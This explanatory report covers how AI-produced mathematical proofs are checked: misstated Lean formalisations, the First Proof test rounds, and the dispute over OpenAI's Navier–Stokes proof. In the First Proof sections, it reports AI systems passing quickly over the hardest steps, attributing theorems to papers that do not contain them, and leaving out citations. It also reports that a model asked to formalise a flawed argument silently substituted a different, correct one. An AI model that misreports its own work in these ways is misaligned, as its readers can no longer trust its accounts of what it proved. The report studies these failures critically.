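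Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran a search that avoided such errors. They had a Gemini-based agent translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44. A person reviewed all 44 and found none misstated. Adamczewski attributes the low risk to the subject, since these conjectures generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, with no long chain of definitions to get wrong.

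Adamczewski then tried other models on the same 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the full run, resolving 147. He did not review the statements again and thinks some are probably misstated. He also rechecked that model's solutions with Comparator, which rejected its submissions for five conjectures whose formal versions had an unusual defect but accepted two other proofs for which the first checker had run out of resources. The total therefore fell from 147 to 144.

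### How formal statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* gives the most detailed account of these errors. The collection now has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems, and nearly half of the statements come from the Erdős list. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. In 252 of these, the written problem was clear but the person or program translating it into Lean made a mistake. Another 23 arose from conventions the source left unstated, and in 16 the source itself was wrong.

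The most common mistakes, 140 of the 291, misstate the written problem, for instance by dropping a condition or confusing "for every" with "there exists". Another 103 come from how Lean treats mathematical objects. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction among them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Whole-number division rounds down, so 1 / 2 × 2 is 0 if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and 1 if it treats them as fractions.

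One of these 103 mistakes was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but in a polynomial such as 1 + x, the coefficients of x^2, x^3 and every higher power are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem of the form "every polynomial with odd coefficients has this property" would have been true whatever the property was. The corrected definition applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the highest power that appears.

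Conventions cause trouble because mathematicians don't usually write them down. A problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of one set plus some member of the other must give a composite number, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. Mathematicians understand this to be about large N. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, and N = 1 refutes it, because both sets must then be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

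Errors in the source are rarer but harder for a Lean programmer to notice. Fifteen of the 16 arose when people repeated a problem. One version of problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs, changed "at most" a certain number of colours to exactly that number, which allowed trivial solutions. The remaining case is problem 728. Formalisation can also improve the written problem. After several attempts to put problem 978 into Lean, its statement on the website gained conditions that the original question lacked.

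### How people check a statement

The main check on a formal statement is for experts to read it. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every addition to Formal Conjectures, and specialists audited the first set of problems before its release in May 2025. But reviewers can overlook a misplaced bracket in a short Lean statement as easily as the person who wrote it.

Contributors therefore also test the definitions on examples with known answers. For example, trying to prove that 1 + x satisfies the definition of odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty version. More than a third of the statements in the collection are such tests or general facts about definitions, and nearly all of them have proofs. Tests work best on edge cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set, where intuition and Lean's conventions are most likely to differ.

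A third method is to have an automated prover try both to prove and to disprove the statement. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection in this way, and people inspect what it finds. If the prover quickly disproves a conjecture that experts believe, that suggests the formal version has lost a condition. A quick proof of a famous open problem is just as suspicious. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections mainly turn up misstatements, as one would expect if misstated problems are much easier than faithful ones. In a draft of problem 918, AlphaProof found a trivial solution that the contributors had missed.

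It also helps to have two people formalise the same problem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. The collection encourages alternative versions of a problem, partly to show different ways of resolving an ambiguity. But agreement between two versions is weaker evidence if both people worked from the same faulty text. For example, two careful translations of the original wording of problem 728 could have been equivalent and equally trivial.

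These methods still leave errors. After release, the maintainers audited a random sample of 100 statements not marked as open. They found 14 that did not match their sources, which they describe as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of those three had a trivial shortcut. If the auditors missed nothing, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 8% to 22%, but the rate of errors that make a problem easier is probably much lower. The 5% in the example of 700 statements is therefore a plausible illustration, though nobody has measured the rate for the Erdős problems.

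The audited sample contained no open problems, for which the error rate may well be higher. Writing out a full proof tends to expose a faulty definition, because a step that should work fails, but an open problem has no proof to write out. The maintainers therefore inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand. They also correct a problem's listed status when necessary. They had chosen a fixed random sample of 100 open statements for testing AI systems, and 17 have since moved to the solved category, three because someone noticed that the literature had already settled them.

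The safest arrangement is for someone other than the finder to write and review the statement before a proof exists. Comparator can then check that the finder's proof proves that statement. This has worked for major results. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. A formal proof confirmed the counterexample, using a statement that was already in the collection. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit a counterexample that had not been found, so readers had much less reason to suspect that Alpöge had disproved a convenient variant.

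Software proofs can also establish less than people assume. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had Claude run a copy of the program on more than 105 million test inputs in April 2026. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs. One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve enough memory. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, where a very large memory request could wrap around to a tiny number, so that incoming data overran the space set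 aside for it. The theorem was still correct, but it covers only decompressing data that lean-zip itself compressed, not opening a malicious file.

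## First Proof and the checking of proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, and AI systems often do the same. Such a proof is checkable if it has enough detail for an expert to decide whether each step follows. But a checkable proof may not have been checked, and experts who check it may disagree. A proof is formally checked only once somebody has written it in a language such as Lean and a kernel has accepted it. A company that announces a checkable proof is claiming much less than one that releases a Lean file that the kernel accepts.

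First Proof, a series of tests run by academic mathematicians, shows how much work it takes for experts to check a proof. Each test gives AI systems ten research problems that the contributors have solved but whose proofs they have kept unpublished. The systems answer in ordinary language, and experts read the answers.

### The first round

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Question 6, for example, asks whether every network contains a large set of points whose connections with one another are weak compared with the whole network. The mathematicians posted encrypted answers alongside the questions and made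 them readable about a week later, on 13 February.

First Proof's organizers had first tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten of the final questions, but experts who read them accepted only two.

The organisers appointed no referees and set no grading scheme. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a public message board, and developers consulted experts of their own. On 14 February OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, produced by a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six had a high chance of being correct, including the one for problem 2. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company no longer thought this of its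 problem 2 attempt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) claims at least five, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

OpenAI says its staff tried successive versions of the model during training and sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy. They asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts to publish. OpenAI admits that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The score of five out of ten partly reflects its staff's judgment.

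Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the agent it had used to search 700 Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions. *RMA* (2026), a paper on another system, notes that Aletheia released no solution for four problems, so the assessors seem to have accepted a solution to every problem for which it released one. A majority is a fairly lenient standard. In its own blind comparison, *RMA* gave each problem to at least three experts and counted a solution as correct only if all agreed.

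The organisers were less satisfied with the round than these scores might suggest. The Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* says the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They also couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had helped the systems.

### The second round

For the next round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Each system got one attempt at the whole set, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.

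One of the four systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, received a single prompt for each problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem and check the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, so there were 39 submissions.

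Thirty referees, three for each problem, read the submissions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees judged each submission, and the editors then settled on a single grade. "Minor revisions" meant the referee was confident that an expert could make the repair without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not get a lower grade, however bad its citations.

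| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The two highest grades counted as a pass. The four systems together passed seven of the ten problems, and the best single system passed six. Of the 39 submissions, 17 (44%) passed. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved problem 6 without the server errors, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

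Momus scored low partly because of how the organisers chose the problems. They had tested the candidates on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and dropped two after a model pointed to an easy route through the literature. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. Momus was therefore tested on problems that its own base model had already failed to solve, whereas the organisers had not tried GPT-5.5 Pro on them. The Princeton team also reported timeouts that corrupted parts of its run.

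The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems would solve it. Problem 6 took its two contributors four or five months, yet two of the three systems that answered it gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth estimated that problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, had taken him about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it.

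### Where referees disagreed and what they found wrong

Referees sometimes disagreed about a grade. On problem 8, they debated whether to ask for major revisions to ProofCouncil's proof or reject it. The proof relied on a "fact" that they thought was probably true but could not find in the literature, and they spent a long time trying to prove it themselves. On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions.

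*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) indicates how often the referees disagreed. To build a test for automatic checkers, it discarded the submissions from the system with the most errors and kept only those of the remaining 30 or so on which the referees agreed. This left 16, of which 13 were flawed and three correct. Some of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so the referees did not necessarily dispute the validity of half the proofs. But anyone who uses their reports as an answer key has to leave out many of the borderline cases.

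The most revealing fault was uneven detail. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to prove routine steps meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest ones, often by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the result. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, it cited a real result but claimed that the result held everywhere. The result holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions of probability zero, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

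Lean would have exposed both gaps, because an author who asserts an earlier theorem without proving it has to add an axiom or leave a "sorry". Referees have to look up the earlier paper and compare its wording with what the proof needs. The FAS Current quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, as saying that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### Why selection favours errors that are hard to see

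Suppose a problem is beyond a system's ability, so all its attempts are wrong. Nine in ten contain an obvious error, which a referee always catches. The tenth contains only a hidden error, which she misses half the time. If the system submits an attempt at random, she has a 5% chance of accepting it. If it instead writes many attempts and discards every one with an obvious error, whatever it submits has a hidden error, and she has a 50% chance of accepting it, even though she reads just as carefully.

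A sound kernel rejects both kinds of error, so the same filtering would leave its rate of false acceptance at zero. Filtering helps on problems that a system can sometimes solve, because it makes a valid submission more likely. But it also makes a referee's record with ordinary mistakes a poor guide to how well she will catch mistakes that have already survived a search for errors. In the formula for the reliability of an accepted proof, which the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture illustrated, filtering raises a referee's f, the share of invalid proofs that she accepts.

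This kind of filtering is common. OpenAI's staff did it by hand in the first round, and harnesses check their own drafts before submitting one. The filters can let many errors through, as Aletheia's AI verifier did in the Erdős search. *QEDBench* (2026) found that AI judges gave university-level proofs systematically higher marks than human experts did. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking agent that the notes' author helped to build, then found one.

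Aletheia made two attempts at problem 7 of the first round, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) judges one valid and the other invalid. The invalid text contains two proofs, and the second depends on the first, which has a well-concealed fatal error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting the flawed step. An AI checker was also liable to reject the proof for the wrong reason, by objecting to an assumption that specialists routinely make. To test whether their checker could find the real error, the researchers removed the second proof and stated the assumption explicitly.

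Nobody has measured how often First Proof's referees miss such errors. They did their main reading over two days, with about three submissions each. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture spent years on it and still missed mistakes. But First Proof's submissions were far shorter, at up to twelve pages, and each had at least two expert readers who could consult a known solution, so a missed error is less likely, though still possible. Formalising the 17 proofs that passed would give a first estimate of the referees' error rate.

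### What referees can judge and a kernel cannot

Some of the problems have no single statement that a kernel could test. Problem 3 of the second round concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The condition fails for p = 0.6, because with two equally weighted coins, both must land heads to reach a weight of 0.6, and the chance of that is only 0.36.

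Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved that the inequality holds for p up to 10^-46, and they thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that appeared to be new. It also showed that the inequality fails for every other p between 1/3 and 1. Referees passed this partial answer. They rejected the answers from the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which were presented as settling every p up to 1/3 but relied on lemmas that their sources did not seem to contain. Lean could check any of these theorems once someone had formalised it, but people would still have to judge how much of the question an answer must settle to pass.

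Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that they count. A kernel can confirm that a formula gives the right numbers, but people have to decide whether the objects are natural. The referees liked ProofCouncil's version best. One first-round question asked for an explanation of how to solve a large system of equations efficiently, which is even less like a statement one could give to Comparator.

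Referees also judge novelty and credit. They were impressed by ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, which used a different approach from the human solution and established a stronger intermediate result. On problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, three systems passed by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of the original. Two of them did not cite his paper, although they reused even its labels. Referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of submissions. These faults matter for working out how much of an argument a system found for itself.

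Formalisation is also still impractical for many subjects. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a test in Lean can include only problems stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. A Lean version of problem 10 would need definitions of several advanced objects from the theory of von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional collections of operators. Referees can already judge solutions to such problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the verdicts are subjective and that people have to repeat the work for every new system.

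### What ten fixed problems can show

Fixing the list in advance prevents a developer from leaving out failures. Everyone can see that no system solved problem 4 and that ProofCouncil lost an answer to a technical fault. Keeping the proofs unpublished also rules out the simplest form of contamination, in which a system repeats a solution it has read. However, problem 2 shows that closely related work in the literature can help almost as much.

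A fair score on a fixed list applies only to problems like those on the list. First Proof's problems have short proofs, and people already know they can be solved. The organisers also filtered them with AI models. A system that passes on 60% of the problems might do much better on routine lemmas and much worse on famous open problems.

Ten problems are also very few. The organisers said the first round had too few questions to count as a benchmark. If a system passes on six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

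First Proof (2026) reports that in a third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil, now using newer models, answered nine of ten problems correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had answered five correctly in June. These last two scores alone don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, though other evidence may. Two systems that each solve 60% of comparable problems would differ by at least two about half the time if each attempted its own set of ten. Larger gaps are more informative. Humanize, a harness built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems, of which ProofCouncil solved nine, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

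The third round also discouraged systems from submitting doubtful proofs. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an unanswered problem scored zero. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Siege solved 30% of the problems on the list, which is the figure to use when estimating how many such problems it can solve. But 60% of the answers it submitted were correct, and a reader deciding whether to believe one of its proofs before a referee has read it should start from that figure.

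## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over its origin

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI picked the problem itself, after hearing rumours about other people's work, and its staff guided the search. In First Proof's second round, by contrast, the organisers picked the problems, kept their solutions private and allowed no human help. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof, so mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem from the start, but it was much less clear how much the model had done by itself.

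### Four ways to win the prize

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, f is an outside force such as gravity or stirring, and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. Friction tends to smooth the motion out. But the term (u·∇)u, which describes how the flow carries its own velocity along, can make small swirls stronger. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving that way, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, called a blowup.

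In two dimensions, the motion always stays smooth. In three, mathematicians knew only that it stays smooth for a short time, or forever if the fluid starts slowly enough. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
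|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | None | The same as in A |
| C | All of space | Smooth | For some smooth start and some smooth force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | Smooth | The same as in C |

OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The official problem statement allows this, because anyone proving C or D may choose both the initial velocity and the force.

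The force makes the problem easier, but not trivial. You can choose a velocity that blows up and solve the equation for f, but f will usually blow up as well, and Fefferman's conditions require it to stay smooth at all times. A simpler equation shows how this might be avoided. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² + f. If f is zero, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.99, y is 100 and is growing at a rate of 10,000, even though f is zero. If y grew at the rate f alone, the same growth would require f to be 10,000 at that moment and to become infinite as t approaches 1.

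OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution that is similarly driven mostly by the fluid's own motion. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

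C is the claim that no solution with finite energy stays smooth. Proving it therefore requires both finding a solution that blows up and showing that any two solutions with the same initial conditions and the same force are identical.

### Why many mathematicians care more about the unforced case

A blowup without a force, in a fluid filling all of space, would disprove A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. But a blowup with a force leaves A open, because a fluid with no force acting on it might still never blow up.

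According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts write the problem without the force because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup occurs. The magazine suggests that some may therefore regard the solution as a loophole, and that it is unclear whether the method can work without a force. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, sensibly classes the result as resolving a specified form of the problem. OpenAI answered a question that Clay had asked, although many specialists had the version without a force in mind.

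### How OpenAI says it found the proof

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and it decided to try the model on all six still open. Besides Navier–Stokes, these were the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, the P versus NP problem about the limits of fast computation, the Yang–Mills problem from quantum physics, the Hodge conjecture in geometry, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture in number theory. OpenAI also tried the model on "a few other high-impact problems", which it does not name, and some easier ones.

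The company used groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could exchange messages, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. It gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. One of the easier problems was the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup with no outside force in about 50 hours.

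OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) quotes Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, describing the staff's role as "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". When a further trained version of the model became available, the staff switched the agents to it.

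The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from the number of tokens and OpenAI's public prices that the solution cost between $6 million and $10 million, and the whole effort between $15 million and $20 million. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten results of August cost about $2,000.

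OpenAI did not announce a solution to any of the other five Millennium problems that September. Its staff had taken agents off those five as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the results do not show that the model's success rate on such problems is one in six. The same model later produced the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October.

### What Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved

The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had tested Claude on OpenAI's ten August problems. They had been working on related equations for about a year, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. They started from a method called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed to produce blowups with an outside force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forces were rough,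 but on 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force.

They released this result late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. At the same time they released similar results for fluid in porous material and for the Boussinesq system, a simplified model of fluids whose density varies. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that they also published Lean files. The article's headline was soon out of date, because OpenAI released its own paper and Lean files the same day.

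### What Buckmaster alleged and what OpenAI denied

In a statement published with the results, Buckmaster alleged that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI before it sent its first prompt. He was also worried about the drafts they had kept in Codex. According to Scientific American, he said that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, denied that the model had been given their prompts but would not say whether its training had included user data. Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used the drafts. He later told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI had "far more knowledge of what we were doing than they let on", and added that "they" could mean the agents.

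The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster alleges Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make their conversations public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before the pair released it. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck as telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof". OpenAI also says that it contacted the pair on 6 September to offer a joint announcement because it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It credits them with proving the forced Euler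 result first.

OpenAI at first said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that an internal investigation had settled the matter. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the company's conclusion that what Buckmaster had typed into Codex "could not have influenced the system in any way", whether through training or otherwise. This denial is much stronger, but it is based on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

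OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two teams' approaches "appear to be different". The difference is clearest for the Euler equations, where OpenAI's blowup has no force and Buckmaster and Alpöge's does. But Buckmaster's suspicion is about Navier–Stokes, and Howlett reports that OpenAI's proof there uses a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have started from the same papers. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed forcing over several years, the agents could read a copy of the internet, and OpenAI had told some groups to work on the forced statements.

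The dated messages between the agents would be more informative than a comparison of the finished proofs, because they should show when forcing first came up and what the agents had just read. They would not settle the question about training. Someone would have to examine the training data for that.

### What the dispute can and cannot change

The proof is equally reliable whether or not OpenAI is telling the whole truth about its origin. Even if the worst suspicion is true and the agents worked from the pair's private drafts, Lean would still accept the same file.

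Who deserves credit depends largely on whether the drafts contributed. If they did, Buckmaster and Alpöge deserve a share of the credit for Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI wronged them by using private work without permission. If they did not, the pair still have priority on forced Euler, and OpenAI has it on the forced Navier–Stokes result. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit for forcing either way, as Buckmaster insists.

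The agents' degree of autonomy is in doubt even if nobody saw the drafts. OpenAI's staff chose which statements to give to which groups, noticed that the Euler solution was promising, and passed ideas around. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. OpenAI says that the ideas its staff passed on came from the agents' own intermediate results, so the help may have been more like management than mathematics, but it was still human help. 10,000 agents and a team of researchers produced the proof together in four days, and it would be a mistake to credit it to a single model given only the problem.

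An undisclosed source could also weaken the inference about the model's ability to find a strategy. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A strong system solves the problem half the time, with or without a hint. A weaker system also solves it half the time if someone supplies the strategy, but only 1% of the time if it has to find the strategy itself. A success without a hint therefore favours the strong system by 50 to 1, while a success with the strategy supplied favours neither. Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the strategy leaked. The weaker system's chance of success becomes

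0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%,

and the odds in favour of the strong system drop from 50 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. A leak does not have to be likely to matter a lot.

Even so, a leak would not make the achievement small. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not reached Navier–Stokes, so somebody or something still had to extend the method to a fluid with viscosity and write a complete formal proof. A leak would weaken the evidence that the system can choose an approach to a famous problem more than the evidence that it can carry one out.

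### The state of checking by December 2026

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that OpenAI's Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the check with a current version of Lean and a separate checker. Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches C and D. It helps that Clay settled the official wording long before OpenAI had a proof, so the wording could not have been chosen to fit the proof.

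Checking OpenAI's 166-page paper is a separate task. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of it with the Lean files and found that the arguments differ. They first show how this can happen with a small example, the fact that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

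In OpenAI's paper, one lemma limits how sharply the solution of a simpler equation can vary. To control the solution's derivatives up to a given order, the written version uses derivatives of the input up to four orders higher, and the Lean version uses five. The written argument relies on a sum over a two-dimensional grid whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, while in Lean they shrink like the inverse fourth power. Such a sum is finite for any power above two, so both versions can be correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. A more serious mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be identical, where the Lean version uses a different argument to reach a different estimate of the pressure.

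Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, but they do not claim that it is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it need not prevent specialists from comparing one paper with its Lean files. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

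Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to be generally accepted, so Clay cannot award the prize before late 2028. News coverage up to late November mentions no journal publication. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

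### A reliable proof that few people understand

The mathematicians NPR spoke to in September believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he was also unhappy with his own, which he said he had rushed out because of OpenAI.

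A proof is reliable if readers have good reason to believe that the theorem follows from the axioms, and Lean can give that reason to someone who knows nothing about fluids. Understanding a proof means knowing which ideas make it work, why they work and where else they might apply. Until recently, a reliable proof was usually also understood, because people could check a proof only by following it. The proofs of the four colour theorem were an early, partial exception, because people understood the overall plan but left the computer to go through the cases.

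Clay wrote in its short description of the problem, which *Navier-Stokes Equation* reproduces, that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The mathematician Terence Tao compared solving such problems with AI to having machines lift weights for you at the gym. He also told Metz that once a guide has shown people one path to a hidden waterfall, they spend less time looking for other paths.

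Ding's study suggests that poor explanation is common in AI mathematics. It compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems, including this one, with 58 papers by people on the same problems. The human papers scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher on explaining methods and about 1.1 higher on raising questions for later work, while the AI accounts put more emphasis on having solved the problem. The scores come from programs that look for wording patterns, and the AI accounts come from only a few sources, so the study only roughly measures how people and companies present results, and doesn't measure how much anyone understands.

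Later, in October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed that the Lean proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They published the Lean files but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". In a November post quoted by Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

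Understanding the forced Navier–Stokes proof might show whether anyone can remove the force. In a 79-page paper of 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claim to have found a blowup without force. One of the paper's key steps depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check it.

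## Announced solutions and the number of problems tried

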